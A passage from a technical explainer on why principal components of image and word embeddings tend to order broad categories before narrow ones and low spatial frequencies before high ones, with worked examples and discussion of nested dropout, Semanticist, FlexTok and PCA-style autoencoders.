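A distinction that applies to half as many images therefore has to be √2 (about 1.4) times as large to have the same variance.

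### Cats, dogs, cars and trucks

A simple example is a code with three entries. The first equals *a* for animals and −*a* for vehicles. The second equals *b* for cats, −*b* for dogs and 0 for vehicles, and the third equals *b* for cars, −*b* for trucks and 0 for animals. So a cat has the code (*a*, *b*, 0) and a truck has (−*a*, 0, −*b*).

If the four kinds are equally common, the entries average zero and are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the three entries. Their eigenvalues are a², b²/2 and b²/2. The broad distinction comes first unless b² exceeds 2a².

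The squared distance between a cat's code and a dog's is 4b², and between a cat's and a truck's it is 4a² + 2b². The first is larger exactly when b² exceeds 2a², which is the condition just given. So in this balanced collection, the narrow distinctions lead only if a cat's code is farther from a dog's than from a truck's.

If we add another level to the tree, with two breeds or models of each kind, there are four new distinctions, each applying to a quarter of the images. With a = b = 1 and the new distinctions the same size, the eigenvalues are 1, then 0.5 twice, then 0.25 four times. Each level has a total variance of 1, but the finer levels divide it among more directions, so their components are smaller. Keeping only the first of the seven components would discard two thirds of the variance.

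### Uneven collections

Now suppose 90% of the images show animals, with cats and dogs still equally common, and cars and trucks still equally common. The mean of the first entry is 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a, so its variance is a² − (0.8a)² = 0.36a². The cat–dog distinction applies to 90% of the images and has variance 0.9b², while the car–truck distinction has only 0.1b². With a = b = 1, the cat–dog distinction is now the first component, although every cat, dog, car and truck has the same code as before.

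If the share of animals in the collection is P, the broad distinction has variance 4P(1 − P)a² and the cat–dog distinction has variance Pb². When a = b, the cat–dog distinction becomes the leading component if animals make up more than three quarters of the collection.

| Collection (a = b = 1) | Animals or vehicles | Cats or dogs | Cars or trucks | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half animals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
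| 90% animals | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
| Half animals, with varying pose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 |

Asperti's paintings are a real example of this dependence on the collection. Geneticists, who use PCA to look for population structure in DNA, know the problem well. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed that the distance between two populations on the first component depends on how long ago they separated, but their positions relative to the origin depend on the sample sizes, with the larger sample closer to the origin. For 80 genomes from one population and 20 from the other, the variance between the groups is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 64% of what it would be with equal samples. McVean also modelled nine populations on a grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours. The first two components reproduced the grid when the samples were equal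 but distorted it when they were unequal.

McVean's remedy is to draw samples of similar size from each group. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* objects that equal samples are not enough, because the groups may contribute unequally to the covariance for other reasons. The example with four kinds of picture supports this objection, since the narrow distinctions still come first when the classes are equal in size and b = 2a. Equal sampling removes one cause of a misleading order, but it requires choosing which groups to equalise. A collection with equal numbers of each dog breed and each car model can still have far more dogs than cars if it includes far more breeds than models.

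### Pose and other factors that every image shares

Some properties vary across all pictures, whatever they show. Suppose a fourth entry of the code is 1.2 when the subject is on the left and −1.2 when it is on the right, independently of the kind of subject. Its share p is 1, so its variance is 1.2² = 1.44. It comes before the difference between animals and vehicles even in the balanced collection.

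A narrow distinction can also account for a lot of variance if different categories share its direction. If one direction separated young from old animals and also new from old cars, images across the whole collection would contribute to its variance. This may help explain the GAN results. Härkönen and colleagues found directions in BigGAN that shifted or enlarged huskies, lighthouses and barns alike. Every class contributes variance along such directions, whereas only dogs contribute along one that just changes a dog's ears.

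A component can also mix pose with category. Suppose three quarters of the animals are on the left and three quarters of the vehicles are on the right. The covariance between the pose entry and the broad entry is then 0.6, and the covariance matrix for these two entries has 1.44 and 1 on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are about 1.86 and 0.58. The first component has a weight of 0.82 on pose and 0.57 on category, so a traversal along it would move the subject and turn an animal into a vehicle at the same time. PCA can't recover the two original directions because its components have to be uncorrelated, and pose and category are correlated in this example.

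Whitely et al. (2025) provide an extreme example, with 72 photographs of one car taken every 5 degrees around a circle. Each picture has 110,592 pixels, but the pictures differ mainly in camera position. Because they all show the same car, no component can represent a category, as with a GAN trained on one kind of object.

The sizes a and b also depend on training. Mehta and Bonner defined four coarse classes from AlexNet's components. As in their comparison with eight classes, these overlapped on AlexNet's first two components but separated in a network trained on those classes. Training can also give simple features more of the variance than complex ones, even when both are equally useful.

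### Components with equal variance

In the balanced example, the cat–dog and car–truck distinctions both have variance 0.5. Every direction in the plane they span then has the same variance, so PCA may return the two original directions or the same two turned by 45 degrees. One of the turned components has cats and cars at one end and dogs and trucks at the other. Someone who saw its extreme images could easily invent an explanation for that grouping, but a new sample would probably produce a different grouping.

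The plane is meaningful because it contains both narrow distinctions but not the broad one or the pose. So it makes sense to interpret components with equal or nearly equal variances as a group. A small difference in variance doesn't help much. With 51% animals, the two variances are 0.51 and 0.49, which in principle determines both directions, but with 49% animals their order is reversed. In a modest sample, chance variation can easily be larger than this gap.

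In a balanced tree, the components for the same level have equal variance, so a coarse-to-fine order can at best hold between groups of components, not within a group.

### How a linear network learns a hierarchy

The argument so far takes the codes as given. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how a network could learn to arrange its codes this way. The paper studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. The input x identifies an item, and the network predicts the item's features as ŷ = W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are weight matrices. The item's code is W¹x, the vector between the two layers.

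A small example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one feature of its own, such as the rose's petals. Each item therefore has 3 features, and it shares 2 of them with the other member of its kingdom and 1 with each member of the other kingdom.

Saxe and colleagues show that the singular values of the table of items and features determine what the network learns and when. For a regular tree, the squared singular value for a distinction is an item's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to the neighbouring category. This is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3 for animals versus plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for both canary versus salmon and oak versus rose. The singular values are therefore √3 ≈ 1.73 for the broad distinction and 1 for each narrow one.

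Let s be the singular value of a distinction and a(t) how strongly the network expresses it at time t. Starting from small weights,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the speed of learning. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, because each layer's weights grow in proportion to the other's. A stronger distinction therefore pulls ahead early. The time it takes to learn one is about

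t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε),

where ε is the initial strength. With ε = 0.0001, the narrow distinctions in the example take about 1.6 times as long as the broad one. A network with a single layer has no such feedback, and all three distinctions take nearly the same time, τ ln(s/ε).

After training from small weights, the variance of the codes along each distinction is proportional to s, so the variances have the ratio 1.73 to 1 to 1. In the table of features, the ratio is 3 to 1 to 1, so the codes' variances are in the same order but closer together. Partway through training, the gap in variance between the broad distinction and the narrow ones is larger, because the network has already learned the broad one and has barely begun to learn the others.

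Saxe and colleagues then prove that this order holds for larger trees. They generate each feature by giving it a value of +1 or −1 at the root and letting it flip with a small probability along every branch. Items with a more recent common ancestor then share more features, and the singular values always decrease from the broadest level of the tree to the finest.

### When a hierarchy doesn't lead to that order

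The result depends on how features are distributed over the tree. Saxe and colleagues give cases where a middle or lower level has the largest singular value. This can happen when neighbouring categories have opposite features, not just different ones. For example, suppose an item's similarity is 1 to itself, −0.3 to the other item in its branch and 0 to items in the other branch. The squared singular value is then (1 − 0.3) − 0 = 0.7 for the broad distinction and 1 − (−0.3) = 1.3 for the narrow one.

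They suggest this may explain the "basic level" in psychology, the intermediate level at which people most readily name things, such as "bird" instead of "animal" or "robin". *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) connects the same idea to image generators by showing formally that diffusion models belong to the same family of hierarchical probability models as Cobweb, a program that sorts examples into a tree of concepts. That supports the idea that a generator can represent a hierarchy, but it doesn't establish which level the leading principal component of a code would correspond to.

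Some features also cut across the tree, as sex does among animals. Saxe and colleagues add a single feature, being brightly coloured, to the canary and the rose. At the finer level, the canary is then grouped with the rose and the salmon with the oak, although the salmon's features haven't changed. If we subtract the mean, as PCA does, the components' variances are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. The first component still separates animals from plants, the second separates bright items from dull ones, and the third groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. One feature could rearrange the finer distinctions this much because they had equal variance before it was added.

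A small category may not produce a recognisable component at all. Saxe and colleagues analyse a category of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, hidden in a noisy table of Nₒ items and N_f features. The network can learn it only if

SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1,

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the features are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26 and can be learned. With only 30 items it would score 0.95, and the matching component would point in an unrelated direction. So even when a narrow category exists in the data, the later components of a finite collection needn't reveal it.

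### What the theory leaves out

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the weights start small and balanced, and that learning is slow. Their network receives a separate input for each item and learns to predict a list of that item's features. An image encoder receives pixels, which are strongly correlated, and has no such list to predict. The theory also doesn't cover decoders that generate images or the random input of a GAN.

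Nonlinear steps also matter because almost every practical network has them. Saxe and colleagues compare their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which also separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends this type of analysis to networks with ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero, and again uses a table of animals and plants. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks how much training examples affect one another in the toy hierarchy from Saxe and colleagues. This influence peaks when the model begins learning a new level of the hierarchy and can change sign as the model moves to a finer level, so the same example can help at one stage and hurt at another.

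*Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (2026) shows rigorously that some two-layer nonlinear networks learn a constant component first, then a linear one, then nonlinear ones, while keeping what they learned earlier. Learning in stages therefore isn't limited to linear networks, but the order of the stages follows the mathematical complexity of the components. The stages would match a category tree only if the broad categories were also simpler to compute.

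### A proof for words

The closest thing to a proof that coarse categories come first in learned vectors is about words. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. They assume that this tendency, corrected for how common each word is, is always positive and falls with distance in the tree. For a tree where every branch splits in two, they prove that the split at the root comes first, followed by splits lower down. A larger subtree includes all the similarities within the smaller subtrees it contains, so its strongest split has an eigenvalue at least as large as theirs.

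One of their trees has seven words: organism at the top, plant and animal below it, then flower, tree, bird and fish. They fit the curve 1.967e^(−1.235d) to the tendency of words at distance d to co-occur. On this curve, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern in which all seven words have the same sign. The split between plants and animals comes second, with an eigenvalue of about 2.71. The two finer splits come third and fourth, tied at 1.80, as in the example with cats and cars.

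Because of such ties, Nava and Wyart compared groups of leading components instead of single ones. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting word and measured how much the space spanned by the first k predicted components overlapped with that spanned by the first k actual ones. The overlap was much higher than for shuffled words, both for word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and for the vectors that Google's language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

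This fits *LiteEmbed*'s finding that the first component of CLIP's text embeddings separates broad categories. But the proof assumes perfectly balanced trees and counts each word once, however common it is. Neither condition holds for a collection of images. PCA on image codes counts every photograph, so a thousand photographs of terriers have a thousand times the weight of one photograph of a tractor.

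*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a similar order in a model trained to predict the next word of simple stories. It groups words by their signs on one to five leading dimensions, and the groups run from verbs and non-verbs to finer distinctions such as tense. As with Mehta and Bonner's median splits, each added dimension divides the groups further, so they would get narrower whatever order the dimensions came in. Two other findings are more informative. The distinction between verbs and other words came before tense, and the model learned broader categories faster. But the coarsest distinction here is grammatical, so a coarse category in a picture would have to come from some other regularity.

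### Why low spatial frequencies come first

A spatial order has a different explanation, which applies to pixels even if the pictures contain no recognisable objects. In large collections of photographs, the relation between two neighbouring pixels is about the same wherever they are in the frame. Consider a row of N pixels whose ends are joined, so that the covariance between pixels m and n depends only on the distance m − n. Call it c(m − n). Applying the covariance matrix to a wave of frequency k gives

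Σₙ c(m − n) e^(2πikn/N) = λₖ e^(2πikm/N), where λₖ = Σ_d c(d) e^(−2πikd/N).

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue λₖ is the average power of the images at that frequency. PCA therefore ranks the waves by power.

In natural images, low frequencies have the most power. According to *Everything at Every Scale* (2026), the average power of a wave of frequency k closely follows k⁻² over a wide range, so doubling the frequency divides the variance by four. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the observation to papers from 1987 and gives one explanation, that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

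As in the category tree, the fine level has no less total variance than the coarse one. The number of waves with frequencies between k and 2k grows as k², because they fill a ring in a two-dimensional plane, and each wave's power falls as k⁻². Every doubling of frequency therefore contributes about the same total variance. The number of waves below frequency k also grows as k², so a component's variance falls roughly as one over its rank, not one over its rank squared. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) also distinguishes the decay of the ranked eigenvalues from that of the frequency spectrum, and warns that a power law doesn't imply that whole images follow a bell curve.

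Ties in variance are common here as well. A wave and a copy shifted by a quarter of a wavelength have equal variance, so PCA can't determine where the light and dark bands should fall.

In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), the principal components of 400,000 natural image patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, look like waves. They would be exact waves only for infinitely large images, but the book attributes the pattern to translation invariance, not to the underlying structure of the pictures. Dyer and Kording (2023) make the same point about recordings of brain activity in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. Smooth signals shifted in time produce wave-like components even when nothing in the brain oscillates, and very different datasets can share the same components.

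Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, compared 50,000 small photographs with fractal noise, random patterns whose power also falls as frequency rises. The photographs and the noise looked nothing alike, but in both, the strengths of different waves were almost unrelated. Fractal noise contains no animals or vehicles, so PCA can find a spatial order even in images without object categories.

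### Why waves don't separate categories

Moving the subject of an image usually leaves its category unchanged but changes the image's value on a wave. For example, if a broad wave is bright on the left and dark on the right, a picture of a white cat has a high value when the cat is on the left and a low one when it is on the right. If cats and trucks are each equally likely to appear anywhere in the frame, the average picture of each is a single uniform colour. Both categories then average zero on every wave, so their averages can differ only in overall brightness or colour.

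This may explain why the components of ImageNet's pixels gave poor labels in Mehta and Bonner's experiments, while sex appeared among the leading components of face photographs. The faces are aligned, so a wide jaw or a low hairline falls in the same part of the frame in every photograph and doesn't average out. In aligned photographs, components that run from coarse to fine spatial detail can therefore also run from broad to narrow categories.

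The same reasoning applies to only some latent codes. If the statistics of an autoencoder's grid of vectors are the same at every position, the principal components of the whole grid should also be waves. A CLIP embedding is a single vector with no positions in it, so we can't use the argument from translation to predict the order of its components.

Torralba and Weiss's theory suggests why such an embedding might be ordered by something else. They analyse contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, such as crops, and different codes to other images. One part of the training objective spreads the codes out, and that part alone is best satisfied when the codes have equal variance in every direction. For some simple alterations, the network can fully satisfy both parts of the objective by dividing each frequency's strength by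 its average power. This removes the natural dominance of low frequencies, so there are no leading components.

Harder alterations force a trade-off. In the case Torralba and Weiss solve exactly, where only the last layer learns, the most variance goes to the directions that the alterations disturb least relative to how much those directions vary between images. Many other directions get none, so the codes have low rank. The leading components then capture the most stable properties of an image, which need not be the ones that account for the most variation in pixels. If cropping often moves the subject but rarely changes what it is, category should be more stable than layout.

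CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions instead of two versions of a picture. By analogy, its leading components should reflect the information that pictures and captions most reliably share, and captions mention the kind of object far more often than its exact position. Torralba and Weiss didn't analyse CLIP, so this is only a plausible explanation for why its codes emphasise content while GAN codes emphasise pose. One could test it by training the same encoder on captions that describe only where things are, then checking whether the first components mainly encode position.

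## Which coarse-to-fine orders are built in by design or training?

PCA ranks directions in codes that already exist, so any order it finds is a by-product of how those codes came about. Engineers can also deliberately build an order into a generator through its layers, the steps in which it makes a picture, or the way they train its code. Some of these built-in orders look much like the one in the DALL-E 2 account. But if a code starts with broad content because its training rewarded that, its order is weak evidence about the principal components of codes trained without such a reward.

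### Layers and denoising steps

A StyleGAN generator starts from a 4 × 4 grid and repeatedly doubles its resolution, so its first layers can only arrange large areas. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) found that the early layers of GANs that generate scenes mostly set the spatial layout, middle layers the kinds of objects, and late layers the lighting and colours. Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2023) found a similar order for materials in *Unsupervised learning reveals interpretable latent representations for translucency perception*. In their StyleGAN, trained on photographs of soap, early layers changed the object's shape, middle layers its translucency, and late layers its colour.

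A component's rank does not determine which layers receive it, because StyleGAN normally feeds every component of w to all its layers. *EigenGAN* (He, Kan and Shan, 2021) ties directions more closely to layers by giving each layer its own small orthogonal set, but the network learns these directions through adversarial training, not from the variances of existing codes.

In diffusion models, the order is one of time. In the formula for a partly noisy image, a component with variance λ in the clean images contributes t²λ to the variance, and the noise contributes (1 − t)². The two are equal when

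t/(1 − t) = 1/√λ.

A broad wave with λ = 100 therefore matches the noise at t ≈ 0.09. A wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power, so it matches the noise only at t = 0.5. *“Principal Components” Enable A New Language of Images* cites theoretical work that describes generation in this order, where the model generates low frequencies first and uses them to determine the higher ones.

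This sequence follows the variances of the pixels' principal components, but it is the order in which the parts of a picture take shape. The latent code itself is the starting noise, which remains isotropic.

### Nested dropout

The standard way to train an ordered code is nested dropout, which Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014). At each training step, the method picks a random number b, keeps the first b of the code's K entries, sets the rest to zero, and asks the decoder to reconstruct the image. If p(b) is the probability of picking b and C_b is the reconstruction error with b entries, training minimises

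C = Σ_b p(b) C_b.

The decoder always receives the first entry but receives the last one only when b = K. Information in the first entry therefore reduces the error at every step, while information in the last one rarely helps.

Suppose an encoder is trained on the four codes from the first worked example, with their mean subtracted. Across the codes, each of the two numbers has variance 5, and the principal components have variances 8 and 2. The encoder stores two numbers for each code, and training keeps only the first number half the time and both numbers the other half. If the encoder stores the original two numbers, dropping the second gives an error of 5, so the average error is 2.5. Storing the first principal component and then the second lowers the average to 1, and storing them in reverse order raises it to 4. All three versions reconstruct the data perfectly when nothing is dropped,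 so ordinary training would not favor any of them.

Rippel and colleagues prove a general version of this for an autoencoder with a linear decoder. PCA gives the lowest possible error for every b at once, so any optimal solution must do the same, and its decoder's first b directions must span the first b principal components. If the decoder's directions must also have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, they are the principal components, ordered by variance.

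The proof requires every value of b to have a nonzero probability. If training never cut the code between entries 3 and 4, those two entries would always be kept or dropped together, so swapping them would not change the loss.

These are the principal components of the autoencoder's input data. For ordinary photographs, they are mostly waves, with low frequencies first, so a linear ordered code would run from coarse to fine spatial detail and would usually separate categories poorly. Rippel and colleagues saw a similar spatial trend in a network with binary codes trained on the pixels of small photographs. The patterns that the code's 100 entries responded to became finer from the first entry to the last.

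In practice, the method gives later entries little training. In that network, the chance of keeping more than 50 entries was about 0.5%. Rippel and colleagues therefore fixed each entry once it had stopped changing and moved on to the next.

They wanted ordered codes for compression and image search. To find pictures similar to a given one, their system follows the first bits of that picture's code down a tree, and each bit narrows the set of matches. The matches looked more alike as the sets became smaller. But nesting alone guarantees that the sets shrink, as with Mehta and Bonner's median splits.

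### An ordered code for a diffusion decoder

*“Principal Components” Enable A New Language of Images* presents Semanticist, which applies nested dropout to a modern image autoencoder. Semanticist encodes an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens. The default version uses 256 tokens of 16 numbers each. In the encoder, each token can draw on the whole image and on earlier tokens, but not on later ones. This one-way dependence, called causal, orders the tokens but doesn't make the first ones more important.

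The importance comes from the training. At each step, the system picks a random position and replaces all later tokens with a null token, a learned placeholder that carries no information about the image. A diffusion model then has to remove noise from the image using the remaining tokens. The main text describes a single null token shared by all positions, but an appendix describes one for each position.

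The abstract promises "mathematically guaranteed decreasing explained variance". The argument in the appendix starts from the noise that the decoder predicts. Let ε̂(∅) be its prediction from the noisy image alone, with no tokens, and let Δᵢ be the change in the prediction when token i joins the earlier ones. Leaving out some scale factors, the prediction with k tokens is

ε̂(z₁, …, zₖ) = ε̂(∅) + Δ₁ + … + Δₖ.

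If training has reached the best possible solution, no adjustment to any token's contribution Δᵢ can reduce the remaining error, so the error should be uncorrelated with each contribution. The researchers add one token at a time and conclude that the contributions are also uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up, as in PCA. Finally, they state that the variances decrease because training makes each token explain as much as possible of what the earlier ones left over.

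That last step doesn't follow. A counterexample is a set of four pictures that all differ from one another by the same amount, encoded with tokens that can each have only two values. The best first token divides the pictures into two pairs, and the decoder draws the average of the pair containing the picture, which removes a third of the squared error. The second token identifies the picture and removes the other two thirds. The contributions are uncorrelated and the code is optimal at both lengths, yet the second token explains twice as much as the first. Semanticist's tokens hold far more than one bit each, but the argument doesn't depend on that limit.

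The argument also applies to the tokens' contributions to the predicted noise, which are different from the tokens themselves. Two tokens could be strongly correlated and still make uncorrelated contributions. And the argument assumes that one decoder can be optimal for every number of tokens. A linear decoder can, as Rippel and colleagues showed, but a nonlinear one may do better with ten tokens only by doing worse with one.

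The measured order is better evidence than the proof. The researchers computed the average error of the noise predictions with different numbers of tokens. They counted the error with no tokens as 0% explained and the error with all tokens as 100% explained. The first tokens contributed the most, and later ones contributed less and less, along a curve much like that of PCA.

### What the first tokens contain

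The researchers also trained linear probes to classify images from their tokens. Accuracy was highest with few tokens, reaching up to 63.5%, and fell gradually as more were added. They conclude that the first tokens store the kind of object and that the details in later tokens make it harder to identify.

The early peak is good evidence that the first tokens contain a lot of category information. The decline is harder to interpret, because a longer code still includes all the tokens of the shorter one. A probe that received every token separately could ignore the later ones, so the decline must come from how the probe combines the tokens or how well it learns from so many numbers, not from a loss of information.

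The result also doesn't show whether broad categories come before narrow ones, such as "animal" before "husky". ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, so a probe that picks the right class 63.5% of the time is already making many fine distinctions. The kind of object does seem to come before the details of the particular picture.

In a second test, CLIP classified the reconstructed images, and its accuracy kept rising as the number of tokens grew. So although a probe does best with few tokens, later tokens still help the decoder produce a recognisable object.

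To generate new images, the researchers trained an autoregressive model on only the first 32 of the 256 tokens. It reached an FID of 2.57, compared with 3.80 for a similar model that predicts all 256 tokens of a conventional code (lower is better). They found that adding later tokens helped less and less, or even made the generator worse. This shows that 32 tokens are enough to guide the decoder to a realistic picture of a requested class, but the other 224 may still matter for a particular picture, because FID compares whole collections of images and doesn't penalize details that the decoder makes up.

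The researchers asked people to compare images reconstructed from just the first two tokens with images that Stable Diffusion generated from a vision-language model's caption of each original. Participants saw the pictures very briefly and chose the one closer to the original. The reconstruction earned one point for a win, half a point for a tie, and none for a loss. The average was close to 0.5 for every version of the code and every viewing time.

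The researchers take this to mean that two tokens convey the overall content about as well as a caption does. That is plausible, but participants would also average 0.5 if they saw too little and guessed. An easier comparison, such as a reconstruction from another image's tokens, would help rule this out. The test also didn't include reconstructions from two later tokens, so it measures how much information the first two hold, not whether they hold a different kind of information from the rest.

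### Why reconstruction order isn't an order of meaning

The researchers chose a diffusion decoder because of a problem they call semantic-spectrum coupling, in which the same parts of a code seem to carry both an image's content and its amount of fine detail. They truncated the codes of older autoencoders and plotted the decoded images' power at each spatial frequency. As they restored more of a code, the images became more recognisable and, at the same time, their frequency spectrum moved towards that of the original. With TiTok, an earlier system that also turns images into token sequences, recognisable content appeared only once between half and three quarters of the tokens were present.

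Semanticist's images have nearly the right spectrum even when most tokens are missing, because the diffusion decoder fills in plausible detail by itself.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. TiTok's decoder was never trained with missing tokens, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. A matching spectrum shows only that an image has the right amount of detail at each scale, not that the detail is in the right place. A photograph of gravel and one of leaves could have very similar spectra. The plots support the claim that the decoder supplies texture, but they can't establish that the tokens contain only meaning.

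Nested dropout itself orders information by how much it reduces the training error, not by meaning, and a small object may contribute little to that error. Suppose a bird covers 1% of a photograph and differs from the sky by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009 to the mean squared error. Making the rest of the sky too bright by 0.05 adds 0.99 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0025. A code ordered by pixel error would therefore correct the shade of the sky before it included the bird.

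KARL chooses how many tokens an image needs to stay within a given pixel error. In *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization*, De Goede, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) found that when they allowed a larger error, KARL often dropped the tokens that showed the subject. In a photograph of a black swan, it preserved the water while the bird broke up into fragments. They then trained a version with a second target, for how much the reconstruction differs from the original in the features of DINOv3, a pretrained vision encoder. When they set that target to zero, the subject stayed recognisable with far fewer tokens.

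The most useful comparison is with a version that has only the DINOv3 target. It reconstructed images about as well as KARL, but its tokens were 7 to 17 percentage points better for finding images of the same class. Two codes can therefore preserve an image about equally well but differ considerably in how easily one can read its category from them.

Semanticist also uses a pretrained encoder in training, applying REPA to the decoder with features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Without REPA, reconstructions from all the tokens were about as good, but those from the first few were significantly worse. So the content of the first tokens depends partly on what DINOv2 had learned, and nested dropout alone might have made them less meaningful.

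### Discrete tokens in FlexTok

*FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method with discrete tokens. It encodes each image as 1 to 256 tokens, each with one of 64,000 possible values. The decoder is again a relative of diffusion models, with REPA as an additional training target. The researchers report that the coarse-to-fine order emerges from nested dropout and the training objectives; they don't derive it from a theorem about PCA.

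They tried two ways of choosing how many tokens to keep. If every number from 1 to 256 is equally likely, the last token takes part in only one of every 256 training examples. Choosing only powers of two, from 1 to 256, trains the later tokens much more often. But tokens 129 to 256 then always appear together, so nested dropout no longer ranks them among themselves. The order holds only between groups of tokens, much as principal components with equal variance have no fixed order among themselves.

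FlexTok was tested in one of the ways that the DALL-E 2 figure lacks. Bachmann and colleagues generated the tokens for a prompt once and decoded them from ten random starting points. With few tokens, the ten pictures differed, and the differences shrank as more tokens were added. These differences roughly measure how much the tokens leave undetermined. For "a red apple", 4 to 16 tokens were enough, while "graffiti of a rocket ship" benefited from all 256.

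The first tokens seem to specify broad kinds of things. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) takes single values of FlexTok's first token and decodes each from several random starting points. The pictures form groups such as plants, bags, food and furniture. Limited capacity alone doesn't explain why these groups are so broad, since the token has 64,000 possible values, more than enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. However, the paper shows only a small selection of examples and doesn't count how often the decodings agree.

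Later tokens can narrow the category. For a prompt that describes a corgi's head as an exploding nebula, the first two tokens gave an artistic picture of a dog, and later tokens added the breed and the background. Bachmann and colleagues also generated images for each ImageNet class and had a classifier identify them. Accuracy rose quickly with more tokens and levelled off at around 32, while the match between images and longer text prompts kept improving. This evidence comes closer to the DALL-E 2 account than any other evidence on built-in orders, but it too lacks separate scores for broad and narrow categories.

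Enforcing an order during training can also reduce image quality. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) compares models that apply nested dropout in none, some or all of their training steps. Applying it in every step made the tokens easier to predict but slightly worsened the generated images, because packing so much into the first tokens hurt reconstruction. The paper settles on applying it half the time.

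### Autoencoders modelled on PCA

Three systems from 2026 are designed to reproduce more of PCA's properties in a nonlinear autoencoder. They differ in how they rank the entries of a code and in what their mathematical results cover.

| System | What creates the order | What the mathematics establishes |
|---|---|---|
| PCAE | Larger penalties on the variance of later entries, with distances preserved | PCA's order for rotations of the data; preserved distances in the ideal nonlinear case |
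| PCA-VAE | A PCA layer between encoder and decoder | The principal components of the encoder's output, once the layer has converged |
| ODIN | Reconstruction from the first entry, the first two, and so on | PCA's order for linear networks |

*PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty Σ γᵢσᵢ² to the reconstruction error, where σᵢ² is the variance of entry i and the weights γᵢ increase along the code. Variance is penalized least in the first entry, which encourages the network to put most of it there. With component variances of 8 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 1.5, putting the larger variance first gives a penalty of 0.5 × 8 + 1.5 × 2 = 7, while the reverse order gives 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 8 = 13.

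A network could lower the variance penalty by shrinking the whole code, so PCAE also penalises any mismatch between two codes' distance and the distance between their images, measured along the curved surface on which the images lie. Zhan and colleagues prove that shrinking never lowers the total penalty if all the variance weights are below 2. The variance of an entry is half the average squared difference between two random codes, so reducing a squared distance by 1 lowers the variance penalty by less than 1 but raises the distance penalty by 1. A perfect match is possible only if the surface can be laid flat without stretching, like a rolled-up sheet of paper but unlike a sphere.

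Preserving distances solves the units problem from the discussion of sensitivity, where rescaling an entry changed its variance without changing any picture. In PCAE, a large variance means that the images differ a lot. But the distance between them is derived from the images as data points, so the order can still put a change in lighting before a change in what the picture shows.

The experiments mostly test how many entries a code needs. On two sets of synthetic images with four and five varying properties, PCAE put 99% of the variance into exactly four and five entries in every run. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct from every leading group of entries needed 7.4 and 6.2 on average. On photographs of celebrities, when the researchers kept only the first 16 of 64 entries, PCAE's images were the most realistic of the five methods, with an FID of 59.4 against 62.8 for the next best. With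 all 64 entries, another method did slightly better. Zhan and colleagues don't examine whether the first entries represent broader properties than the later ones.

Of these systems, only *PCA-VAE* has a code made of actual principal components. Its PCA layer keeps a running estimate of the mean and leading components of the encoder's output, and updates it with every batch of images because the encoder changes during training. The components are ordered by their variance in the encoder's output, and nothing in the training makes the decoder respond most strongly to the first one.

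The researchers trained PCA-VAE on 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and varied the first five components for one of them. The first changed the brightness, the second turned the head, the third made the face look more masculine or feminine, the fourth changed the shading, and the fifth changed the amount of hair. In the StyleGAN2 faces that Härkönen and colleagues studied, apparent gender came first, so the order differs between the two models even though both were applied to faces. PCA-VAE's eighth component mixes gender with smiling, and its tenth mixes gender with sunglasses. Making the components orthogonal evidently doesn't separate attributes that tend to occur together in the photographs.

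*Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed, 2026) presents ODIN, a method close to nested dropout without the randomness. At each training step, ODIN reconstructs the data from the first entry of the code, then from the first two, and so on, and adds up the errors. A further penalty discourages correlations between entries. The researchers prove that a linear network trained this way recovers the principal components in the right order, apart from signs, if the components have distinct variances. They don't claim this for nonlinear networks.

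Reconstructing from every group slows training. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, an autoencoder of this type with a 64-entry code took 204 seconds per pass through the training data, while PCAE took 9 seconds. The slowdown matters less in ODIN's experiments, which use short codes.

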